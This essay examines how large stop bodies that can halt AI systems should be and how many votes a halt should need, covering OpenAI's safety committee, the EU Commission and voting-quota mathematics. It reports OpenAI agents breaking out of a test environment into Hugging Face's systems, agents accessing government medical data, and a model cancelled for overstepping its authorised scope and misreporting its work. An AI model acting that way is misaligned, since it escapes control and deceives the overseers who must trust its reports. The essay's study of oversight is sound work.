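# How large and how unanimous should bodies empowered to halt AI systems be?

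## Who can halt an AI system today

The companies that build the most capable AI systems (frontier models) test each new one for dangerous abilities before offering it to customers. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a board committee can overrule a decision to launch a model. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the executive of the European Union, has also been able to order a model off the European market. The number of members in any such body, and the number who must agree before it acts, affect how often it makes two kinds of error. It may let a dangerous system go ahead (a missed halt) or stop a system that was safe enough (a needless halt). With the same members and the same evidence, a voting rule that makes missed halts rarer makes needless halts more common. Whoever designs the body therefore has to decide how many needless halts are worth accepting to avoid one missed halt.

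Hardly anyone has tested how size and voting rules affect committees that oversee AI. Most of the relevant research concerns juries, laboratory experiments on conformity and the mathematics of voting, and it is unclear how far any of it applies to AI oversight. The bodies that exist today are documented, but the records are incomplete and usually omit the voting rule.

A stop body is a board, committee or council with authority to halt an AI system. A halt is a binding order, so advice does not count. The quota is the number of members who must vote to halt before the halt takes effect. On a committee of five, a quota of five is unanimity to halt, because a single refusal lets the system proceed. A quota of one is unanimity to release, because the system can proceed only if every member approves. People call both rules "unanimous", although the first makes halting as hard as possible and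 the second makes it as easy as possible. The default is what happens to the system when the body fails to reach a decision.

A member's detection rate, *d*, is the chance that they judge a dangerous system dangerous, and their false alarm rate, *f*, is the chance that they judge a safe system dangerous. A member with *d* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1 misses one dangerous system in five and raises a false alarm about one safe system in ten. Adding members helps less than one would expect from these rates when there is shared error, meaning mistakes that members make together because they rely on the same evidence or think alike. A deciding vote is one that changes the outcome, given how the others voted (the academic term is "pivotal"). Defection means abandoning support for a halt under pressure, without new evidence.

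### Four things a halt can mean

Blocking a release keeps a finished model from customers, but staff may go on using it inside the company, so a block does not protect against harm that starts there. For example, in July 2026 OpenAI agents working on a test of hacking ability broke out of their testing environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One of the models involved was unreleased.

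Pausing training halts a model while it is still learning. Withdrawal happens after people have come to depend on the model, so a needless withdrawal probably harms outsiders more than any other kind of needless halt. OpenAI did something close to a withdrawal when it deactivated the unreleased model that played a key part in the Hugging Face breach (Fortune, 2026). No customer lost anything, so the case is weak evidence of how willing the company would be to pull a popular product.

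Stopping a running job is the smallest of the four acts and the most urgent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*, describes OpenAI's procedure. An automated alert summons researchers and security engineers, who pause the job if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI says it aims to fully automate shutdown for severe cases. A committee that has to convene, read a file and vote can hardly work at that speed, so any body empowered to halt AI systems has to leave such halts to on-call staff or software and review them afterwards.

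The 30-minute rule also sets a default, which is to pause the job when the responders are unsure. A training run, by contrast, normally continues until somebody orders a pause. The default for a release depends on whether the launch needs the body's approval or only the absence of its objection, and this is hard to establish at OpenAI.

### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI sets out its ordinary procedure in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal policy on risks of severe harm. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The April 2025 version covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the framework remained the foundation of its approach.

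Staff first run automated tests on the model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments. The group judges whether the model has crossed the "High" or "Critical" threshold. If it has, staff write a report on the safeguards, and the group recommends deployment, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes others. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without hearing from the group, which under the framework "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'".

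By the definition above, the Safety Advisory Group is not a stop body, and its composition supports that conclusion. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members for one-year terms, appoints the chair, and decides whom to reappoint. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, so a vote of the members could not bind anyone, even within the group.

One halt in the framework is supposed to follow from a finding rather than a vote. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. People at OpenAI still judge whether the model has reached the threshold, write the standard that ends the halt, and judge whether the new safeguards meet it.

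The Safety and Security Committee sits above OpenAI's leadership and is a stop body in the full sense. At first it could only make recommendations, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member. In September 2024 Altman left the committee, and it gained the authority to delay launches until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's safety concerns (Fortune, 2024).

A year later, OpenAI promised two states that the committee would keep those powers. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there, not to object when it turned its business arm into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission). The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit and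 can impose safety requirements on the company, which may go as far as "halting the release of models or AI systems". It has this power even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. A member who distrusts the tests may therefore vote to halt a model that passed them all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power among the commitments Delaware secured.

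The California memorandum partly protects the committee's authority. OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to that authority. The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The company therefore cannot reduce the committee to an advisory role without the state knowing. But the notice does not give the attorney general a veto, and the memorandum does not require the committee to tell the state when it has considered a halt and decided against one.

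The scope of the power is less clear than the quotation suggests. Both states' texts mention releases, but neither mentions pausing a training run or shutting down a system already in use. The committee oversees "model development and deployment", and its power to require mitigation measures is broad enough that a member could argue it covers a training pause, though a chief executive could also argue that it doesn't. An auditor should want this settled in writing before a dispute arises.

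It is also unclear what happens to a launch if the committee cannot decide. California's memorandum provides for a contract between the nonprofit and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over company actions on safety and security. If a launch needs that approval, the model stays unreleased until the committee decides. In the Preparedness Framework, leadership makes the go/no-go decision, the committee "can review decisions", and the board may reverse them, so a launch that leadership has approved can go ahead without a committee decision. Journalists have tended to describe the stronger version. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026), for example, describes the committee as having final authority over releases. The memorandum is the later document and the one a court could enforce, so it probably prevails where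 the two conflict. The contract would settle the question, but the memorandum does not reproduce its terms.

### Who sits on the committee

In late 2025 the committee had four members. Its chair was Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The others were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general who had run US Cyber Command; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former Sony executive. According to Inside Philanthropy, D'Angelo is the only person still on the board who was a member when it briefly removed Altman in 2023.

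In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to the committee. Christiano is an AI alignment researcher who led alignment work at OpenAI until 2021. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he is to stay out of OpenAI matters and model evaluations. The announcement does not give the committee's total size, but it previously had four members, so the best estimate is now five, assuming nobody has left.

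Most of these people also direct the company whose products they may have to stop. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reported that the three members other than Kolter also sat on the company's board in 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that nearly all Foundation directors serve on both boards to keep incentives aligned and "avoid fragmented governance". Kolter and Christiano attend company board meetings as observers without a vote. If the committee has five members, three are therefore company directors, and under a simple majority those three could carry or defeat a halt without the two outsiders.

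To address this overlap, the agreements with the states require company directors and committee members to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers also train directors who sit on both boards on this duty every year. The rule gives members who want to halt a system a good answer to colleagues who bring up revenue. It is less useful against a member who sincerely believes the mission requires a fast launch, or one who has heard management's case for the product at every board meeting for a year. Members who all hear that case could plausibly make the same mistake, and a legal duty of loyalty does not remove that risk.

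California and Delaware also asked for more separation within a year of the restructuring, by which time a second Foundation director was to serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano's appointment meets Delaware's wording, which asks for at least two such directors, including the chair. California's wording is "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit), and it is debatable whether someone who joined eleven months later counts as current.

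Neither agreement specifies the committee's size, its quorum or the number of votes it needs to act. California's memorandum cites a written consent of the nonprofit's board, dated 15 September 2024, for the committee's powers but reproduces only one clause of it, so the rest of that document or the bylaws may contain a voting rule. The default under Delaware corporate law is a majority of the committee members present at a valid meeting, unless the corporation has set a stricter rule. With five members present, that would mean three votes. This is a reasonable guess at OpenAI's rule, but the public agreements are just as consistent with requiring one vote or all five.

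Outsiders also cannot infer the rule from the committee's conduct. O'Brien reported that Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that the commitments could be "a really big deal" if board members took them seriously, but could also have no effect in practice. He thought it was too early to tell.

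### Other companies and the European Commission

Other developers divide the decision differently, and they revise their policies often enough that an auditor should check the current text. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in 2025, left the decision to deploy with the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to share it with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and they can choose directors but do not rule on individual models. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 sent plans for models near a danger threshold to internal councils for approval. Microsoft's framework from the same month gave the final decision to the executives responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates. Under all three policies, the people who made the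 operating decision worked for the company.

The European Commission is the clearest example of a body outside the companies that can halt an AI system. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, it can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Constantin dates the start of that power to 2 August 2026. The Act calls this a "request", but a provider that ignores one risks a fine, so it functions as an order. The Commission also selects a scientific panel of independent experts, which can alert it to a model that may pose a risk across the EU. Like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the panel cannot halt anything itself.

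The Commission is also unusual in having a public voting rule. Under the EU treaties it acts by a majority of its 27 members, so fourteen votes would carry an order that the full Commission took up. It may also delegate decisions to one commissioner or to senior officials, so very few people could be needed to agree. However, the Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market, as The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) points out. It can withdraw a model, but it cannot block a first release or pause training.

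| Body | Members | Who appoints them | What it can halt | Voting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Advisory Group | Undisclosed in the framework | OpenAI's leadership, for one-year terms | Nothing: it recommends | The chair decides |
| OpenAI leadership | One: the chief executive or a designee | Undisclosed in the framework | Releases and development | One person decides |
| OpenAI Safety and Security Committee | Four in 2025; probably five since September 2026 | Undisclosed in the state agreements | Releases; training and shutdown unclear | Undisclosed in the state agreements |
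| European Commission | 27 | European Council, with the European Parliament's consent | Models already on the EU market | Majority of members, unless it delegates |

### The halts of 2026

OpenAI halted something at least twice in 2026, and in both cases it published its reasons without naming the person or body that decided.

The earlier case followed the Hugging Face breach. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused certain frontier training for two weeks, including some for its upcoming model, Astra. It used the time to isolate its training systems better, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training. It then resumed smaller work under stricter controls, but held back some larger runs for future versions of Astra for longer. On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large run it had paused, and on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments. The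 "two-week pause" was therefore a series of halts that ended at different times, as OpenAI met conditions it had set for itself.

Separately, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in early August OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, and paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements. On 1 September the company concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so, and that the safeguards were now sufficient. It released the model two days later. This is about the closest thing in the public record to a test of the "halt further development" rule. The rule coincided with real delay, but the halt, the new standard and the finding that Astra met the standard all came from OpenAI within roughly four weeks.

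*Path to Astra*, OpenAI's account of the pause, uses "we" throughout and does not identify an individual or committee responsible for the decision. The procedure in the Preparedness Framework implies that the chief executive or a designee would make such a decision, on the advisory group's recommendation.

At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarised a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had expected a major improvement, above all in work without human help. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised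 scope and one on reporting what it had done during a task. A model that oversteps and then misreports is harder to catch. Ha (2026), in *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns*, quoted OpenAI as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The company intended to keep building later versions from the same base model, so cancelling the release did not end development.

Jain gave the reasons for the cancellation but did not necessarily make the decision. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) attributes the choice only to OpenAI. The Safety and Security Committee may have ordered the cancellation, endorsed it, or only heard about it. If leadership had already decided to cancel, the committee had nothing to overrule.

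This seriously limits how well anyone can judge the committee. Both episodes are evidence that OpenAI will sometimes accept delay and embarrassment for the sake of safety, but not that the committee would halt a launch the chief executive wanted, which is what a stop body is for.

### Whether a company should be the one to decide

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credited OpenAI with taking its duty seriously when it cancelled Astra 6.1, but argued that no private company should make this decision, mainly because of the incentives. Having the best model on the market is worth a great deal of money, and some users responded to the cancellation by promising to move to Anthropic. Even if OpenAI continues to behave well, competitors that are behind have reason to ignore safety concerns to catch up. Jackson also noted that OpenAI has repeatedly failed to contain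 its own models and took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. Jackson would have governments assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

OpenAI's own framework lends the argument some support. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its own requirements, provided that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI announces it, and its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's. Even with these conditions, the clause makes OpenAI's standard depend partly on what its least careful competitor does, which is what Jackson fears.

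One reader answered Jackson that OpenAI made the model, so only OpenAI can decide not to release it. That is nearly right as a description of the law before a launch. OpenAI submitted Astra to the US government for review before releasing it (Fortune, 2026), but the American scheme is voluntary and expressly excludes any power to require approval before release, according to The Next Web. The Commission's powers begin later. The reply is a weak argument about who *should* decide, however, because drug makers and aircraft builders also create their products and still need a regulator's permission to sell them.

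Three weeks before the cancellation, Christiano (2026) had given a better reply in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. Christiano accepts much of Jackson's premise, agreeing that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that doing so would take domestic and international coordination. Until that coordination exists, Christiano writes, developers have "a lot of power to unilaterally improve the situation" by slowing down where necessary, sharing evidence about risk and working towards common standards. Christiano asks outsiders to judge every developer by behaviour and results that they can verify.

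The two positions are compatible, and on the evidence of 2026 both seem right. A company committee is the only stop body that can act before a release today, so its design matters now. A public authority with power over releases would be less exposed to the incentives Jackson describes, but moving the decision to a government would not settle how many people should sit on the new body or how many must agree. Christiano's own views show why the quota matters. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that by November 2026 Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover within a year at about 10% and said of the AI labs' work on algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now". A committee member with that conviction could block OpenAI's next release alone under a quota of one, but would have to persuade two colleagues under a quota of three.

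## How many votes it should take to halt

The number of votes required for a halt should depend above all on the ratio of the damage done by a missed halt to the damage done by a needless one. A designer who puts this ratio at 100 believes that one missed halt does about as much damage as a hundred needless ones.

There is no agreed number of votes for halting an AI system. The theory in this section comes mostly from economists who studied how firms pick projects and lawyers who study verdicts. Their algebra applies to any group whose members vote yes or no independently, but the numbers put into it must come from other sources, and for AI they are guesses.

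### The Blackstone ratio

Criminal lawyers have argued about a ratio of this kind for centuries. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in 1769 that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". Voltaire preferred two to one and Benjamin Franklin a hundred to one. American states still disagree, with official ratios from 1:1 to 1:100, and Parisi and Singh (2025), in *Juries in flux*, found that these often fit badly with the states' own jury rules. For example, Alaska and Wyoming both use juries of six for misdemeanours, but Alaska treats a wrongful conviction as equal to a wrongful acquittal, while Wyoming treats it as a hundred times worse.

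The ratio affects a verdict through the standard of proof, which is how sure jurors must be before they convict. In *In re Winship* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt in criminal trials. Justice Harlan wrote in a separate opinion that the choice of standard should "reflect an assessment of the comparative social disutility of each" kind of error. Others, including the legal scholar John Kaplan, had already expressed this idea in numbers. According to *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025), Kaplan reasoned that if a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, jurors should convict only when the probability of guilt is at least 10/11, or about 91%.

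For a body empowered to halt AI systems, failing to act is usually the worse mistake, which lowers the threshold for halting. If failing to halt a dangerous system is R times as bad as halting a safe one, a halt is worthwhile once the probability of danger reaches 1/(1 + R). That is about 9% when R is 10, 1% when R is 100 and 0.1% when R is 1,000. When R is 100, someone who is 95% confident that a model is safe should still want it halted.

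Kaplan's formula leaves out the value of getting a case right. Jellema gives an example in which counting the benefit of convicting a guilty person lowers the standard from 91% to 83%, and other reasonable values put it anywhere from 55% to 95%. Even when a halt is correct, the developer loses a model it paid for. The harm of a missed halt should therefore be measured by how much worse it is to let a dangerous system go ahead than to halt it, and the harm of a needless halt by how much worse it is to halt a safe system than to let it go ahead.

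Some lawyers think the exact figure hardly matters. *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice* treats the ten in Blackstone's ten-to-one ratio as a slogan for a general preference for false acquittals over false convictions. A body that can halt AI systems needs a more exact figure, because several quotas are compatible with the view that missed halts are worse than mistaken ones.

### Lasting harm and temporary halts

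In a criminal trial, the court's intervention is grave and lasting, which is a good reason to make it difficult. With AI, the release is more often the lasting act. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), nobody can collect all the copies. If someone uses a model to build a pathogen, the pathogen will still exist after the model is withdrawn. If the body blocks a release over a worry that turns out to be unfounded, the developer can still launch the same model a month later.

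Preventive detention is a closer legal parallel than a trial, because it also concerns harm that has not happened yet. Jellema considers an imaginary sanction that confines repeat violent offenders for up to two years. Assuming that freeing a dangerous person is ten times as bad as detaining a harmless one gives a standard of proof of about 10%. Jellema judges that far too low and revises the assumed harms until the standard is near 50%. Jellema also notes that regular review makes wrongful detention less harmful, since a later hearing can correct the mistake, and the same is true of halts. The objection to a low threshold is weaker for halts than for detention, because halting a model does some harm to customers and shareholders but doesn't lock anyone up.

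People who agree about the size of a disaster can still disagree a hundredfold about the ratio, because they may disagree about how likely a dangerous model is to cause it. As an illustration with invented dollar figures, suppose a disaster costs $200 billion, enough to count as severe harm under OpenAI's framework, and a needless launch delay costs the developer and its users $200 million in total. The ratio is 1,000 if every dangerous model that goes ahead causes the disaster, 100 if one in ten does, and 10 if one in a hundred does.

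### The case against easy halts

A needless halt is almost certain to cause losses, while the disaster it guards against is speculative. During a halt, the developer loses sales and pays for idle staff and computers. Users lose the model's help, such as finding flaws in hospital software or saving a chemist months of work. These users have no seat on the committee, and few will learn what they missed, so a committee that counts only the developer's revenue will underestimate the harm its halts do.

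A halt may also let a less careful rival take the lead. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, an economic study of how organisations select projects, mention competitors' actions as one drawback of slow decisions, with patent races as the example. The argument is stronger for AI because a rival can both reduce the harm a halt prevents and increase the harm a needless halt does, and each effect lowers the cost ratio. If the ratio starts at 100, an even chance that a rival will soon release something equally dangerous lowers it to 50, because a halt then prevents only half as much expected harm. If losing ground to that rival also doubles the harm of a needless halt, the ratio falls to 25.

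A halt can also be hard to lift. Failing to halt a dangerous system may lead to a public disaster, but a needless halt produces almost no evidence that it was needless, because the system never runs at scale. For instance, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra stopped a dangerous model or a safe enough one. Committee members can expect blame for a disaster and little credit for a product that arrives on time, so they have good reason to leave a halt in place. Meanwhile the team disperses and a competitor takes the lead, so a halt that was meant to be temporary may become permanent.

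Frequent needless halts could also weaken the body. *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015) argues that criminal law's preference for acquittal has side effects on the whole system that could outweigh its benefits. Similarly, executives who see a committee block safe models every few months will probably look for ways to narrow its powers, or will stop bringing it the hard cases.

These are good reasons to keep the ratio well below infinity, but some are better than others. The argument about rivals holds only if the rival is close behind and less careful. Every developer can also make it about every other, and if they all do, nobody halts. As for lifting halts, OpenAI restarted within weeks most of the training it had paused in 2026. This suggests that a halt can end quickly when the developer sets the conditions, but it is weak evidence about halts that an outside body imposes.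 The losses to users seem hardest to dismiss, especially when the halt is a withdrawal.

### Error rates for each quota

Suppose a body has *n* members who judge independently, each with detection rate *d* and false alarm rate *f*, and it halts when at least *k* of them vote to halt. Suppose too that members simply vote as they judge, although they sometimes have reason to vote against their own judgement. The number of votes to halt then follows a binomial distribution, the same distribution as the number of heads in *n* tosses of a biased coin. Write Bin(n, d) for the number of votes when the system is dangerous and Bin(n, f) for the number when it is safe. The two error rates are:

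Missed halt: P(Bin(n, d) < k)

Needless halt: P(Bin(n, f) ≥ k)

With five members, *d* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1, a body with a quota of one misses a dangerous system only when all five members misjudge it, which has a probability of 0.2 to the fifth power, or 0.03%. But it also halts 41% of safe systems, because the chance that no member raises a false alarm is only 59%. The table gives these rates for every quota. Its last column shows the probability that a system is dangerous when exactly that many members vote to halt, assuming one system in twenty is dangerous overall.

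| Quota | Missed halts | Needless halts | Chance of danger at exactly this many votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 41% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 8.1% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 0.9% | 57% |
| 4 | 26% | 0.05% | 98% |
| 5 | 67% | 0.001% | 99.9% |

If halting requires a unanimous vote, this committee lets through two in three dangerous systems, even though each member alone would catch four in five. Lowering the quota from five votes to four removes most of those misses and adds almost no needless halts. The hard choice is among quotas of one, two and three.

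Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how many votes a halt should require. Ben-Yashar (2024), in *Flexibility in committee size and the effect on collective performance*, calculated that five members who are each right 70% of the time reach the correct decision 84% of the time by majority but only 58% of the time under unanimity, if both answers are equally likely to be correct. A stop body would have the same 58% accuracy whether it required unanimity to halt a system or to release one. Requiring unanimity to halt would catch 17% of dangerous systems and release 99.8% of safe ones, while requiring unanimity to release would catch 99.8% of dangerous systems and release 17% of safe ones.

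An auditor also can't infer from the body's mistakes how it weighed missed halts against needless ones. DeKay showed in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996) that a 91% standard of proof can produce any ratio of false acquittals to false convictions, depending on how accurate juries are and how many defendants are guilty. Lawyers often assume the ratio will be ten to one. The error ratio of the committee in the table similarly depends on how many systems are dangerous. With a quota of two, the committee makes about 230 needless halts for each missed halt if one system in twenty is dangerous, and about 12 if half are.

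### Deriving the best quota

Suppose exactly *k* members have voted to halt. Let π be the chance, before anyone votes, that the system is dangerous. Halting is the cheaper choice if the expected cost of going ahead is at least as large as the expected cost of halting:

π · d^k · (1 − d)^(n − k) · C_missed ≥ (1 − π) · f^k · (1 − f)^(n − k) · C_needless

The left side multiplies the cost of a missed halt by the probability that the system is dangerous and that these particular members voted as they did. The right side does the same for a safe system. Rearranging and taking natural logarithms gives:

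k · ln(d/f) + (n − k) · ln((1 − d)/(1 − f)) ≥ ln((1 − π) · C_needless / (π · C_missed))

The best quota is the smallest *k* that satisfies this inequality. Each vote to halt adds ln(d/f) to the evidence of danger, and each vote to proceed subtracts from it. As long as *d* is greater than *f*, every additional vote to halt raises the left side, so if *k* votes are enough, any larger number is too.

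In the example, switching one vote from "proceed" to "halt" multiplies the odds of danger by 36. The left side is −3.94 for one halt vote, −0.35 for two and 3.23 for three. With π at 5%, the right side is 0.64 for a cost ratio of 10, −1.66 for 100 and −3.96 for 1,000. The best quota is therefore three votes at a cost ratio of 10, two at 100 and one at 1,000.

Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush posed the general problem behind this result in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), for a group whose members share a goal but differ in their ability to identify the right course. In *Are qualified majority rules special?* (1984), they derived the best special majority from the group's size, its members' ability and its initial bias towards the status quo. Sah and Stiglitz allowed members to make the two kinds of error at different rates and gave each error its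 own cost. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan gave a general rule that covers these cases in *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1997). Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich gave a compact proof of that rule in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?* (2002), and the inequality above is their formula for the case where all members are equally good.

Sah and Stiglitz count votes to approve a project, so their results must be reversed to apply to votes to halt. On a committee of five, requiring two votes to halt is the same as requiring four to approve. They show that a committee should require more approvals when the projects on offer are worse, so a stop body should require fewer votes to halt when more of the systems it sees are dangerous. They also show that a growing committee should raise its quota, but by less than the number of members it adds. If OpenAI's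 safety committee had members like those in the example and a cost ratio of 10, growing from four members to five would raise the best quota from two to three. At a ratio of 100, it would stay at two.

They also find that when members make both kinds of error equally often, the best rule moves closer to a simple majority as the members become more accurate, because good evidence outweighs disagreements about how bad each kind of error would be. A committee with weak evidence has to rely more on its assumptions, and with AI the evidence is often weak.

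### When the inputs are guesses

At a ratio of 1,000, one is only barely the best quota. The left side of the inequality exceeds the right by about 0.02, and if 4.8% of systems were dangerous instead of 5%, the best quota would be two. Larger changes in the assumptions have larger effects, as the next table shows. Each row after the first changes only one input.

| Assumption | Best quota, ratio 10 | Ratio 100 | Ratio 1,000 |
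|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0.8, *f* = 0.1, 5% of systems dangerous | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5% of systems dangerous | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 20% of systems dangerous | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Members more easily alarmed (*f* = 0.3) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Members miss half of all dangers (*d* = 0.5) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A quota of zero means the body should halt the system even if all five members think it is safe. If each member misses half of all dangerous systems, five votes to proceed still leave a 0.3% chance that the system is dangerous, which is too high when the cost ratio is 1,000. The members should then ask for better tests before they vote.

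The rival argument also affects the best quota, because it lowers the ratio from 100 to 25. In the first row of the table, the best quota rises from two votes to three when the ratio drops below about 27. A designer who accepts both steps of the argument should therefore require three votes of five rather than two. A designer who accepts only the first step, which gives a ratio of 50, should stay with two.

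Asking people for their cost ratios is unlikely to settle the quota. Jellema describes a survey by Scurich and John (2011) about physical restraints in psychiatric hospitals. The median former patient thought one needless restraint was as bad as 141 failures to restrain someone who needed it, while the median doctor thought one failure was as bad as seven needless restraints. The two groups differ by a factor of almost a thousand, enough to move the best quota on the example committee by about two votes. Developers and the people exposed to their models could easily disagree as much, in which case who sets the quota may matter more than the formula.

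A designer who cannot estimate the ratio precisely can still look for the quota that does the least damage if the estimate is wrong. The next table gives the expected loss when the example committee reviews 100 systems, five of them dangerous, with one needless halt counted as a loss of 1.

| Quota | Ratio 10 | Ratio 100 | Ratio 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 40.5 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 11.1 | 41.3 |
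| 3 | 3.7 | 29.8 | 290 |
| 4 | 13.2 | 131 | 1,314 |
| 5 | 33.6 | 336 | 3,362 |

A quota of two is best when the ratio is 100 and nearly ties with a quota of one when it is 1,000. At a ratio of 10, a quota of two results in a loss only 4.4 units higher than a quota of three, whereas at 1,000 a quota of three results in roughly seven times the loss of the best choice. Requiring unanimity to halt does badly at all three ratios. At a ratio of 100, it results in more than three times the loss of halting every system without a vote, which is 95 units.

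For this committee, two votes out of five is a sensible default, but it rests on an average that is sensitive to extreme cases. Because the expected loss rises in proportion to the ratio, a designer who thinks 10, 100 and 1,000 are equally likely should use their mean, 370, which gives a quota of two. Someone who is 99% sure that the ratio is 100 but sees a 1% chance that it is 100,000 gets a mean of about 1,100, which gives a quota of one. A small probability of an enormous catastrophe can therefore determine the quota, and people reasonably disagree about whether it should.

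The calculation also assumes that members err independently. Shared errors make each extra vote, whether to halt or to proceed, weaker evidence of whether the system is safe, so the real committee would do worse than these tables suggest.

A company could avoid some of the guesswork by giving its committee members files on past systems, some with faults that later came to light and some that proved harmless, and recording how often each member calls for a halt. The sample would be small, and old systems are probably easier to judge than new ones, but the results would still be better than assuming that *d* is 0.8.

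### What a count of votes leaves out

An equal count ignores differences in skill. In the general rule, each member's vote carries a weight of ln(d(1 − f)/(f(1 − d))). An expert with *d* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.05 would get about 1.6 times the weight of a member in the example. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich point out that equal votes can still make sense when the rule must be set before anyone knows who will serve, or when votes must stay secret. Both reasons apply to a stop body's charter. Weights would also invite an argument about who deserves them, and a chief executive with an interest in the outcome might well win it.

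A yes-or-no vote also leaves out how confident each member is. Ben-Yashar and Danziger (2014) observe in *When Is Voting Optimal?* that a member who is 51% sure casts the same vote as one who is 99% sure. They show that a group with a common goal generally does better if members state their probabilities and the group combines them by multiplying together the ratio of each member's odds to the starting odds.

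Suppose the same five-member committee has a quota of two and a starting probability of 5%. After reading the file, one member puts the chance of danger at 60%. The other four find nothing alarming and put it at 4% each. If members vote to halt only when they think danger is more likely than not, there is one vote to halt and the system goes ahead. Yet combining the five probabilities gives a 37% chance of danger, far above the 1% threshold for a cost ratio of 100. The one member's strong evidence of danger outweighs the other four's weak evidence of safety, but a count of votes leaves out how strong each member's evidence is.

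However, if the decision depends on stated probabilities, a member who wants a launch can write down one in a million and cancel out everyone else's concern. Under a quota of two, that member can only withhold a vote. Ben-Yashar and Danziger show that nobody gains from misstating a probability when all the members want the same thing, but that is a strong assumption for a committee that includes company directors. A reasonable compromise is to have members write down their probabilities before discussion, then decide the outcome by quota.

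Charters often state quotas as fractions, such as two-thirds, which can mislead when a body changes size. List's *What is special about the proportion?* explains that, in the classical model of jury voting, where every member is equally likely to be right whichever answer is correct, a decision's reliability depends on the margin between the two sides, not the proportion. If members are right 80% of the time, a two-thirds vote to halt of four to two multiplies the odds that the system is dangerous by 16, while one of eight to four multiplies them by 256. A body that expects to grow should therefore state its quota as a number of votes and recalculate it when members join.

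### How engineers set the vote

Engineers at refineries, chemical works and power stations face the same choice with sensors in place of people. An automatic shutdown system monitors a quantity such as pressure and stops the process (a "trip") when enough sensors signal danger. Engineers write the rule as "1oo2" for one out of two, "2oo2" for two out of two, and "2oo3" for two out of three. Sah (1991) compares human organisations to reliable machines built from unreliable parts, and notes that such parts could in theory make a system that never fails, but only with an infinite number of them.

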